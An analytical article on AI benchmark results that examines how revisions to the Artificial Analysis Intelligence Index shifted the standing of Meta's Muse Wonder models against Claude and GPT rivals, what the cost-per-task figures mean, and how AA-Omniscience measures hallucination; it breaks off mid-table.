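Version 5 came out two weeks after Meta's launch and was a severe test of the October ranking. The table shows how far each model trails the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, within each version. Scores are at max effort where the sources give a setting, except for Gemini 4 Argon, which ran at high in version 5.

| Model | Score, October | Points behind leader | Score, version 5 | Points behind leader |
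|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 5 | 57 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 5 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 5 | 49 | 9 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 6 | 44 | 14 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 2 | 50 at most | 8 at least |

GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, came third in version 5 with 55 points.

In its announcement of version 5, Artificial Analysis names Muse Wonder Full as the leader on GDP.pdf but gives no total for it in the text. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If the ranking included Muse Wonder Full, the model scored at most 50 and at best tied for sixth place.

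Muse Wonder Full's three-point October lead over Fable 5.1 therefore shrank to at most one point against Fable 5.1 at max, and to a tie at best against Fable 5.1 at xhigh. Muse Wonder Full also clearly fell behind GPT-6 Astra, going from three points ahead to at least seven behind.

Version 5 also made it clearer how Muse Wonder compares with Fable 5.1. The two were practically tied in October, but in version 5 Fable 5.1 led by five points at max effort and by six at high effort (47 to 41). Muse Wonder at max scored about the same as Fable 5.1 at medium, which had 43.

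The same rough calculation of chance error, leaving out AA-Briefcase, gives a margin of about 2.4 points for the difference between two models in version 5. The margin is wider than in October partly because three tests with 70 tasks or fewer now carry 35% of the weight. A five-point gap is well outside the margin, but the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is inside it, so those two models were effectively tied for first place.

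An earlier revision changed the ranking less. Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by three points in September, before versions 4.2 and 4.3, and still led by two points on version 4.3.2.

### Why the gaps changed

Part of the change comes from the new tests, which spread models further apart. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The gap between low and max effort also grew, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

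Two of the tests that Artificial Analysis removed, SciCode and AA-LCR, had done little to separate models. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the October version of the Index and Claude Sonnet 5, at high effort, scored 32, but they were five percentage points apart on SciCode and six on AA-LCR. They were 28 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed. Removing tests on which nearly all models score similarly gives differences on the remaining tests more weight in the Index.

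The new tests must measure different skills as well as spread the scores more widely, because Astra went from level with Fable 5.1 to eight points ahead of it, and from behind Muse Wonder Full to well ahead. A wider spread alone would have kept the models in the same order.

The component scores point to coding, science and general knowledge. Astra's lead over Muse Wonder grew from one point in October to 13 in version 5. The office tests can explain only a small part of that:

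- On AutomationBench-AA, the two models were level.
- On AA-Briefcase, even the highest rating at the launch of version 5, 1812, would have put Astra only 1.1 Index points ahead of Muse Wonder.
- On GDP.pdf, the best result was 33%, so no model could gain more than 1.7 points from the whole test.

That leaves about ten of the 13 points, or at least nine allowing for rounding, for the other three categories. Astra scored highest on both science tests, with 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% on the hard subset of CritPt. On FrontierCode 2.0, the new coding test, it scored 42%, four points below Opus 5.5. The revised questions in AA-Omniscience probably mattered less, since Artificial Analysis found that results on the new set mostly matched those on the old one.

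The new weights had a smaller effect, even on GDP.pdf, Muse Wonder Full's best test, which lost half its weight. Muse Wonder Full led by ten points on that test against a rival that gave perfect answers in 23% of attempts. That lead was worth one point on the October Index and half a point in version 5. The half-point loss is far smaller than the swing of at least ten points against Astra.

The effect of private tests is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis had already given them more weight in version 4.2 "to prevent gaming". In version 5, five tests with private questions or answers (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt and AA-Omniscience) make up 60% of the Index. If Meta had trained its models on public test questions, their scores should have fallen relative to other models' as the private share grew.

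Muse Ember's results give some support to this suspicion. It tied with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 points overall, but it beat Haiku on two public tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% to 32.8%) and GDP.pdf (22.8% to 20.8%), and lost on two private ones, FrontierCode 2.0 (27.2% to 34.9%) and AA-Briefcase (1521 to 1574).

But Muse Ember's standout result came on a private test, AutomationBench-AA, and Muse Wonder matched it there. Muse Wonder Full's high rating on AA-Briefcase also came on a private test. Muse Ember's coding results could simply mean that it is better at command-line jobs than at changing large software projects. The evidence for different skills is stronger than the evidence for training on test questions, although Muse Wonder's own results on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science would be a better guide than a smaller model's.

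Like Meta's models, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 lost ground to the leader. Version 5 put more weight on work at which Opus 5.5 and Astra were especially strong, and the October ranking had barely reflected how far ahead they were on it.

### After the November releases

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in Meta's comparison. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) both reported that it leads the Index with 65 points. Muse Wonder, at 44, is 21 points behind. Muse Wonder Full is at least 15 points behind if its total is no higher than the ceiling of 50.

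Gaps of this size are far too large to come from chance or rounding, but the time and tokens a model uses still matter. O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task and produced 275 million tokens over the nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. A developer who needs answers within a minute or two could not use the model at the setting where it scored 65.

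Muse Wonder is no longer close to the top of the Index. Its score of 44 equals the median Artificial Analysis gives for models it considers comparable to Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Ember, which Meta released in November, scored lower and competes on price.

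## What counts as a material jump over Meta's earlier models

On 2 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index at xhigh effort and 62 at max. Six weeks later, it gave Muse Wonder 52 and called the model a jump over its predecessors. Muse Wonder's score is lower because Artificial Analysis made the Index harder on 4 and 7 September.

The table lists the scores of each Meta model since April, with one row per model and one column per version of the Index. Changes along a row therefore come from the tests and graders, while differences down a column reflect the models.

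| Model (effort) | April | July to 5 August | 2 September | October (version 4.3.2) | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 52 | 43 | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | – | 51 | 53 | 34 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | – | 54 | 57 | 40 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | – | – | 61 | 45 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | – | – | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | – | – | – | 52 | 44 |
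| Muse Wonder Full | – | – | – | 56 | 50 at most |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (April 2026) gave the first Muse Spark a score of 52. By July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the same model at 43. The model scored 40% on Humanity's Last Exam both times, but its rating for office work fell from 1427 to 1144 after Artificial Analysis moved to a second version of GDPval-AA. A later listing, *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, gives the model an estimated score of 31.

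Re-scoring can also raise a model's score. Muse Spark 1.1 went from 51 to 53 and version 1.2 from 54 to 57 after Artificial Analysis changed its graders and corrected a banking test in August. (The September article lists the 53 next to "July", when version 1.1 was released, but the score that month was 51.) In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), from the day before the change, version 1.2 scored 27% on the banking test and answered 38% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Four weeks later, the same model's figures were 35% and 45%.

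The drop for Muse Spark 1.3 was much larger, from 62 to 48 at max effort. Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for 5.3 of those 14 points, because the model scored 86% on the old version and 33% on the new one, and the test has a weight of 10%.

### The gain on a single version

Artificial Analysis re-scored Muse Spark 1.3 when it introduced version 4.3, five weeks before Meta's launch. The model scored 48 at max effort, which is the right baseline for October. Muse Wonder scored four points higher and Muse Wonder Full eight points higher, assuming that Full also ran at max. Measuring from the xhigh score would make both gains three points larger, but part of each gain would then come from the higher effort setting instead of the better model.

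On version 5, Artificial Analysis lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 37, so Muse Wonder gains seven points over it. Another snapshot of the Muse Spark 1.3 page, titled *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*, lists 36, which would make the gain eight.

The gain looks bigger on version 5 mainly because that version spreads all models further apart. Claude Opus 5.5 led both versions with a score of 58, so it can serve as a fixed point. In October, Muse Spark 1.3 trailed it by 10 points and Muse Wonder by 6, so Muse Wonder closed 40% of the gap. On version 5, they trailed by 21 and 14 points, so Muse Wonder closed a third of it.

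Eight entries have scores on both the September and October scales, so they can be used to estimate what the new models would have scored in September. They are the four Muse Spark entries in the table, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A straight line through those eight pairs of scores puts Muse Wonder at about 64 and Muse Wonder Full at about 67 on the September scale, compared with 62 for Muse Spark 1.3. The apparent fall from 62 to 52 was therefore a rise of two or three points on the old scale. One point on the September scale was equivalent to about one and a half points on the October scale.

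### How the gain compares with earlier steps

Meta had been releasing a better model every month since July, so some improvement in October was to be expected. This table compares the improvements between pairs of models. Both models in each pair are on the same version and, where the effort setting is known, at the same setting.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain on the version in force at release | Gain on the October version |
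|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 to 1.1 | Three months | 8 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.2 | Four weeks | 3 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3 (xhigh) | Four weeks | 4 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 to Muse Wonder (max) | Six weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) to Muse Wonder Full | Six weeks | 8 | 8 |

On the October version, Muse Wonder gained four points over Meta's previous model, which was no more than either of the two gains before it, and it took longer. Differences of one or two points between gains could come from rounding and chance, so they don't show that Meta was slowing down. Still, only Muse Wonder Full's eight-point gain stands out from Meta's normal monthly progress.

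The biggest step may still be the first, from Muse Spark 1.0 to Muse Spark 1.1. The eight points gained in July would be about twelve in October if the conversion rate above also applied to lower scores. That extrapolation is doubtful, because none of the eight entries used to calculate the rate scored as low as Muse Spark 1.0. Meta also had three months to make that gain.

Other developers' new models made similar gains on the October tests. Anthropic gained three points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and seven from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and OpenAI gained six from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Muse Wonder's gain is near the bottom of that range, and Muse Wonder Full's is just above the top.

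This pace matters because the top score was rising too. Muse Spark 1.1 was nine points behind the top model at its release, version 1.2 was seven behind, and version 1.3 at max was four behind, or five after Artificial Analysis re-scored it on version 4.3. Muse Wonder, Meta's best model for developers, improved on Muse Spark 1.3 but came out six points behind, no closer to first place, because the top score had risen from 53 to 58 in the meantime. Muse Wonder Full narrowed the gap to two points.

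### Whether the Progress Index gives a cleaner answer

The straight-line conversion is a crude version of what the Artificial Analysis Progress Index does. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis launched it with version 5 on 27 October, so it wasn't available when the Muse Wonder models were released.

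The method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and puts both on the same scale. In a common form of it,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a method of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its own Capabilities Index.

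Models that have taken both an old and a new test make scores on the two comparable. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 86% on the old Terminal-Bench and 33% on the new one. If a is 1 for both tests, the new one is 2.5 units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 60%, the formula puts it 1.1 units above Muse Spark 1.3 and predicts that it would have scored about 95% on the old test.

This makes the Progress Index well suited to a long history such as Meta's. Muse Spark 1.1 has no score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *Muse Spark 1.1*, has a Progress Index chart instead. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to Epoch's index in November because version 5 covered only the newest models.

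The Progress Index adds less to the comparison between Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, since both models already have scores on two common versions. Its units also have no meaning by themselves. Epoch, for example, fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models can be interpreted. A gain would have to be compared with other gains before anyone could call it large.

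The method usually assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every test, which fits poorly with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored highest of all on one command-line test and far behind on another. Its estimates for old models can also change as new results come in. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use each model's highest-scoring effort setting, so a rise can come from more computation as well as from a better model.

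### Meta's explanation for the gain

Meta attributes the improvement to larger and stronger base models. It also says that Muse Wonder Full is more broadly capable than Muse Spark 1.3, and it published a plot as evidence. Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. People complain of "benchmaxxing" when a model does well only on popular tests, and praise "big model smell" when it seems capable at everything.

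The plot's horizontal axis shows a model's combined score on tasks like those Meta focused on in post-training, the training done after the base model is built. The vertical axis shows its average score on tasks Meta did not target. Each point is one model at one reasoning effort, so each model's points trace a line as effort increases.

With more computation, both models get better at untargeted tasks as well as targeted ones, and their lines rise at a similar rate. But the line for Muse Wonder Full is higher, so at a given score on the targeted tasks, it does better on the untargeted ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta concludes that gains from post-training carry over better to new tasks when the base model is stronger.

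The plot supports the first half of that conclusion, that Muse Wonder Full is relatively better at the untargeted tasks. The second half, about the cause, has much weaker support because the plot compares only two models, which differ in more than their base. Meta says the release builds on its work in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the later training changed too. A better mix of training tasks could produce the same shift without a larger base. To isolate the effect of the base model, Meta would need to give the same post-training to base models of several sizes.

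A second problem is that a line can be higher for two reasons, and both would put a point in the same place. Suppose Muse Spark 1.3 scores 60 on targeted tasks and 40 on untargeted ones, and Muse Wonder Full, at some lower effort, scores 60 and 45. The new model may generalize better, or Meta may have tuned it less heavily to the targeted tasks, so that it scores only 60 on them instead of 66.

Meta also chose both sets of tasks, and a different selection could make the gap larger or smaller. "Untargeted" tasks are those that Meta did not target in post-training, but they may still resemble tasks that it did.

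Version 5 of the Index is a rough outside check because Artificial Analysis, not Meta, chose its tests. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, came out two weeks after the Muse Wonder models. If these models are unusually good at unfamiliar work, their lead over Muse Spark 1.3 should have held up well when the tests changed.

| Model | Lead over Muse Spark 1.3 (max), October | Lead on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
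| Muse Wonder | 4 | 7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 8 | 13 at most |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 21 |

Both Muse Wonder models kept their lead, so their gain was not specific to the October tests. But the leads of the three rival models more than doubled, while Muse Wonder Full's grew by two thirds at most. The new tests therefore provide no evidence that the Muse Wonder models generalize unusually well. They don't rule it out either, because the rivals may have large base models too, and because the scores are rounded, so Muse Wonder's lead could also have more than doubled.

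### Three meanings of "material"

Artificial Analysis also used the word "material" in September, to describe an eight-point rise by Muse Spark 1.3 on CritPt, the physics test. It called rises of two or three points on other tests "modest" and a four-point drop on AA-LCR "minor". Scores on single tests like these move more than scores on the Index. On the Index itself, it described Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 54, as "effectively tied" with a model that scored 55.

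The least demanding standard is that the gain exceeds measurement error, and both models meet it. Muse Wonder's four-point gain in October was at least three points before rounding, about twice the rough margin of 1.4 points. Its seven-point gain on version 5 is well outside that version's margin of 2.4. But every earlier Muse Spark release would also meet this standard, which would mean that Meta makes a material jump about once a month.

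A stricter meaning is that the gain is larger than the usual step. Only Muse Wonder Full meets that standard.

For a buyer, the most important sense of "material" is that the new model can do things the old one could not. If spread evenly over all the tests, Muse Wonder's four-point gain would mean about one more success in every 25 tasks, and Muse Wonder Full's eight-point gain would mean about two. Even small gains can add up in agent work, where one mistake can ruin a long job. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 94% raises its chance of finishing a ten-step job from 35% to 54%.

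However, gains are rarely even across tasks, and the Index total can hide a large change in one kind of work. Muse Spark 1.2 gained only three Index points over version 1.1, but its GDPval-AA rating rose by 260. On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of that size means that judges would prefer the newer model's office work about 82% of the time, so people who used it for reports and presentations would have noticed the difference. Its score on CritPt, a physics benchmark, rose only from 15% to 18%.

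The same is probably true of Muse Wonder. Paying for it brings no clear benefit for workflows across business apps, since Artificial Analysis found that the much cheaper Muse Ember does equally well on AutomationBench-AA. For office projects, Muse Wonder Full leads Muse Wonder by 70 points on AA-Briefcase, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. A user might notice that difference only after seeing many documents from each.

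An improvement is material to buyers only if they can use the model. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), from the French trade press, describes the two models as competitive on paper but held back by their pricing and a lack of support for businesses. In October, the eight-point jump was available only inside Muse Code. Developers using Meta's API got the four-point jump, or seven points if they had been using Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh, the setting Meta had made generally available.

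## What cost per task measures

Cost per task is the average dollar amount that a developer charges to run its model on one Intelligence Index task. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced per-task measures in June, with version 4.1 of the Index, as it moved the tests toward agent work.

At launch, Artificial Analysis said Muse Wonder cost about 40% less per task, most likely compared with Claude Fable 5.1. On version 5 of the Index, Muse Wonder costs 47% less per task than Fable 5.1, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs less than Muse Wonder and scores 13 points higher.

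### From token prices to the cost of a task

Developers charge different prices for three kinds of token. Fresh input is text that the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text that it already processed in an earlier request, which costs less because the developer has stored the results of that processing. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. The cost of one task is therefore

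cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Muse Wonder's prices per million tokens are $4 for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output, according to *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price listing from MapleHill Labs. Meta is the only supplier listed.

Cached input matters so much because an agent's harness sends the whole transcript back to the model at every turn. Suppose a job starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 100 turns. At each turn, the model writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens of results back. At Muse Wonder's prices, the job costs $5.21:

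| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 218,000 | $4.00 | $0.87 |
| Cached input | 11,682,000 | $0.20 | $2.34 |
| Output | 100,000 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | 12,000,000 | | $5.21 |

Without a cache, the same job would cost $49.60. The cache hit rate, which is the share of input billed at the cached price, is 98% here. If it fell to 90%, the cost would rise to $8.90, even though the model did the same work.

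Artificial Analysis takes the token counts from each developer's API. It bases the hit rate on live measurements of what is typical for the model, not on its own test run, so a model's published cost can change without a new test.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price per million tokens, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two fresh ones for every output token. It is $2.94 for Muse Wonder and $0.78 for Muse Spark 1.3. At Muse Wonder's blended price, the invented job would cost about $35, almost seven times its actual cost, because the blend assumes far too much output for an agent. Real agent work has a ratio of input to output closer to the invented job's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model's run of the Index used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, or about 100 input tokens for every output token.

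### Why the average differs from the cost of the whole run

To get from single tasks to one figure, Artificial Analysis averages the costs with the same weights as the Index:

cost per task = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c is the average cost of a task on one test.

The cost of the whole run also depends on how many questions a test has and how often Artificial Analysis repeats them. In September, Fable 5.1 at max effort produced 143.7 million output tokens, which cost about $7,200 at Anthropic's price of $50 per million. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 needed 94 million in July, which cost about $400 at Meta's price of $4.25 per million. Doubling the number of repeats would double these totals but leave the cost per task about the same.

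Cost per task also differs from the cost of the whole run divided by the number of attempts. Version 5 has 6,252 attempts, and 3,000 of them are short factual questions from AA-Omniscience. The 91 office tasks in AA-Briefcase make up only 1.5% of the attempts, but they have the same 15% weight as those 3,000 questions.

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million fresh input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a 98% discount on cached input. At a cache hit rate of 98%, its whole run would cost roughly $20,000, or about $3 an attempt. The published cost per task is $26.54 because the average weights long agent jobs much more heavily. Someone who mostly asks a model short questions would pay far less than the published figure.

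### Why Fable 5.1 cost more than Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it kept the prices of its predecessor, Fable 5, at $10 for fresh input and $50 for output. It cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25. The new model still cost more per task, as Artificial Analysis found when it ran both at max effort:

| Step | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $3.14 |
| Change from higher token use | +$2.02 |
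| Fable 5.1 at the old cached price | $5.16 |
| Change from the cheaper cached input | −$1.40 |
| Fable 5.1 | $3.76 |

Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. At the old prices, the extra output and any change in input would have raised the cost per task by 64%. The price cut for cached tokens reduced that increase to 20%. The cut was $0.75 per million tokens and saved $1.40 per task, so an average task used almost 1.9 million cached tokens.

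Anthropic said that the new model cost 25% less. Digital Matters' blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 Cost* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the cache hit rate, because customers who reuse more input benefit more from the price cut. But token use matters at least as much. The cut lowered the cost of a fixed number of tokens by 27%, from $5.16 to $3.76, close to Anthropic's figure. Customers whose token use didn't grow could have saved about that much, while those whose use grew as it did in the tests paid more than before.

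The result also depends on the effort setting. At xhigh, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 a task, less than Fable 5 at max, and scored three points higher.

### Muse Wonder's saving of about 40%

Muse Wonder appears to have cost $4.54 per task at max effort in October. If that was 40% less than another model's cost, the other model cost about $7.57 per task.

Fable 5.1 fits this best. It scored one point above Muse Wonder on the Index, and it cost $3.76 per task on the easier September tests and $13.04 on version 5, so $7.57 in between is plausible. GPT-6 Astra had the same score as Fable 5.1 but is an unlikely match because it costs less than Muse Wonder on version 5.

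Meta's lower prices are enough to explain a saving of this size. Muse Wonder's fresh input and output cost 60% less than Fable 5.1's, and its cached input costs 20% less. If both models used the same number of each type of token, the saving would be between 20% and 60%, depending on how much of the bill came from cached input. This leaves out Anthropic's extra fee for storing text in the cache. A saving of 40% would mean that cached input made up half of Fable 5.1's bill.

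Muse Wonder's token use can only be estimated roughly. On version 5, it takes an average of 18 minutes per task, which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing output tokens by speed. In October, its speed was about 145 to 162 tokens a second. At that speed, it would write around 157,000 to 175,000 tokens per task, costing $3.13 to $3.50. Output would then account for about half of its $6.95 cost per task on version 5, and input for the rest.

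The October saving was also measured against Fable 5.1's most expensive setting, max effort. Fable 5.1 scored 53 at both max and xhigh effort, and in September xhigh cost 28% less than max. If the same was true in October, Fable 5.1 cost about $5.48 at xhigh, and Muse Wonder cost only 17% less than that.

### What Muse Wonder Full costs

Muse Wonder Full has no API price, so the only real prices available are those of the two Muse Code plans that include it. Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026) lists them as Power, at $50 a month, and Maximum, at $200.

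A subscriber's cost per task is the monthly fee divided by the number of tasks completed that month. On the Power plan, ten tasks a month would cost $5 each and 100 would cost $0.50 each. The Power plan becomes cheaper per task than Muse Wonder's October cost of $4.54 at 12 tasks a month, and the Maximum plan does at 45. This comparison assumes that the subscriber's tasks are about as long as those in the Index and that the plan allows that many.

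The subscription fee does not show how much computation a task needs. One could instead count Muse Wonder Full's tokens and apply Muse Wonder's prices. That would show whether Muse Wonder Full uses more tokens than Muse Wonder, but the dollar figure would be hypothetical, since Meta could charge more for its stronger model.

Artificial Analysis could not calculate a cost per task for Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort in September, but by October it could. The figure was $1.60, compared with $1.37 at xhigh effort. If Meta brings Muse Wonder Full to its API, the same kind of comparison will be possible. Until then, the saving of about 40% applies only to Muse Wonder, and the cost per task of Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, is unknown.

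### From $0.55 to $6.95

Low cost had been one of Meta's main advantages. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 a task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh cost $0.55, the lowest of any model that scored 59 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, which had the same score of 61, cost $0.95 and $0.94.

Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task on version 5, more than 12 times the September figure for Muse Spark 1.3, but most of the increase comes from the tests. The table breaks the increase into steps that each change one thing.

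| Step | Cost per task | Increase | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh), September to October | $0.55 to $1.37 | 2.5 times | Tests |
| Muse Spark 1.3 in October, xhigh to max | $1.37 to $1.60 | 1.2 times | Reasoning effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) to Muse Wonder (max), October | $1.60 to $4.54 | 2.8 times | Model |
| Muse Wonder (max), October to version 5 | $4.54 to $6.95 | 1.5 times | Tests |

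The two changes of tests together multiplied the cost per task by 3.8, and the change of model multiplied it by 2.8. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 added long office projects and harder command-line jobs, and version 5 raised the share of agent work further. Version 5 also made Muse Spark 1.3 at max 1.5 times as expensive per task, raising its cost from $1.60 to $2.39.

The new tests raised some models' cost per task more than others'. Muse Spark 1.2 went from $0.40 in September to $0.97 in October, while Muse Spark 1.1 went from $0.26 in July to $1.38. The older model now costs more per task than its successor, at the same token prices.

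Higher prices can account for the whole increase in cost per task from Muse Spark 1.3 to Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder's prices are 1.3 times as high for cached input, 3.2 times as high for fresh input and 4.7 times as high for output. Its cost per task is 2.8 times as high, which is within that range, so it may have used about as many tokens as its predecessor.

Using more tokens can also raise the cost per task when prices stay the same. Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh cost 38% more than Muse Spark 1.2 in September, mainly because it used about 57% more input tokens per task in agent work. Its output token use rose by about 8%.

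### Whether the saving held on version 5

On version 5, Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task and Fable 5.1 costs $13.04, so Muse Wonder is 47% cheaper. That saving has held since October and probably grown a little, though the change is uncertain because the October figure is rounded and Fable 5.1's October cost is inferred from it.

The comparison with other models is much less favorable. Artificial Analysis published the costs of the October rivals with version 5.

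| Model (effort) | Index, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 49 | $13.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
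| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder costs 11% more per task than Astra and more than five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. Fable 5.1 was the most expensive of the ten leading models that Artificial Analysis showed with version 5, so comparing almost any model with it would have made that model look cheap.

Even the saving over Fable 5.1 may disappear when the two models have similar scores. Fable 5.1 scores 43 at medium effort, one point below Muse Wonder at max. If Fable 5.1 costs less than 53% as much at medium as at max, it is cheaper than Muse Wonder at that level. This is likely, because lowering the effort can cut the cost sharply. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs a tenth as much at low as at max.

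Muse Ember shows the effect of price most clearly. It scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder and costs about a fiftieth as much per task. Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens for its fresh input and $0.50 for its output, a fortieth of Muse Wonder's prices, and $0.004 for its cached input, a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's price. The two models must therefore use similar numbers of tokens, and nearly all of the difference in cost comes from Meta's prices.

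Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same score and the same prices for fresh input and output, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember uses roughly a third as many output tokens, and its cached input is 60% cheaper.

### Cost per success

Cost per task includes failed attempts, and developers charge for those too. A buyer who needs a finished job may care more about the cost of each success:

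cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $10 per success. One that costs $4 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $8 per success, so the model with the higher cost per task is the better buy. This calculation assumes that the buyer can keep trying until an attempt works, but a model may fail the same task every time.

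Muse Ember is so cheap that failures alone hardly affect the comparison. It passes 40.9% of attempts on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and GPT-6 Astra passes 59.1%. At their average Index costs, that is $0.34 per success for Muse Ember and $10.56 for Astra. (The actual costs on this test may differ from the Index average.)

But someone usually has to check whether an attempt worked, and that cost belongs in the calculation as well. If checking costs $20 an attempt, the order changes:

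| Model | Success rate | Model cost per attempt | Cost per success with free checking | Cost per success with $20 checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 40.9% | $0.14 | $0.34 | $49.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | $6.24 | $10.56 | $44.40 |

Astra is cheaper when checking an attempt costs more than about $14, which is not much for work that an engineer has to review.

The same reasoning reduces Muse Wonder's cost advantage over Fable 5.1. Treating their version 5 Index scores of 44 and 49 as success rates, which they are not, gives a rough estimate. If checking is free, Muse Wonder costs $15.80 per success and Fable 5.1 costs $26.61, a saving of 41%. If checking costs $20 an attempt, the saving falls to 9%, and if it costs more than about $47, Fable 5.1 is cheaper.

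## What the hallucination rate measures

In November, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 17.4% for Muse Ember, Meta's low-cost model. The rate covers only the questions that Muse Ember did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of its answers that were false. Muse Ember was wrong on about 14% of all the questions and almost 40% of those it tried to answer.

A model can lower its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, by learning more or by declining more questions. Meta's models lowered theirs mostly by declining more questions.

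### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics.

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognized publications. It made vague questions more specific. For example, it changed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to ask which Privy Council case did so in 2020. It also removed questions about the source instead of the subject, such as when the documentation for a version of Python was last changed. The team wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so it then tested them on models from many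 developers to make sure the final set was hard.

The model works from memory, with no documents and no web search. Its instructions name the topic, ask for the answer alone and tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then compares the answer with a reference and gives one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place:

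| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer | 28.0 |
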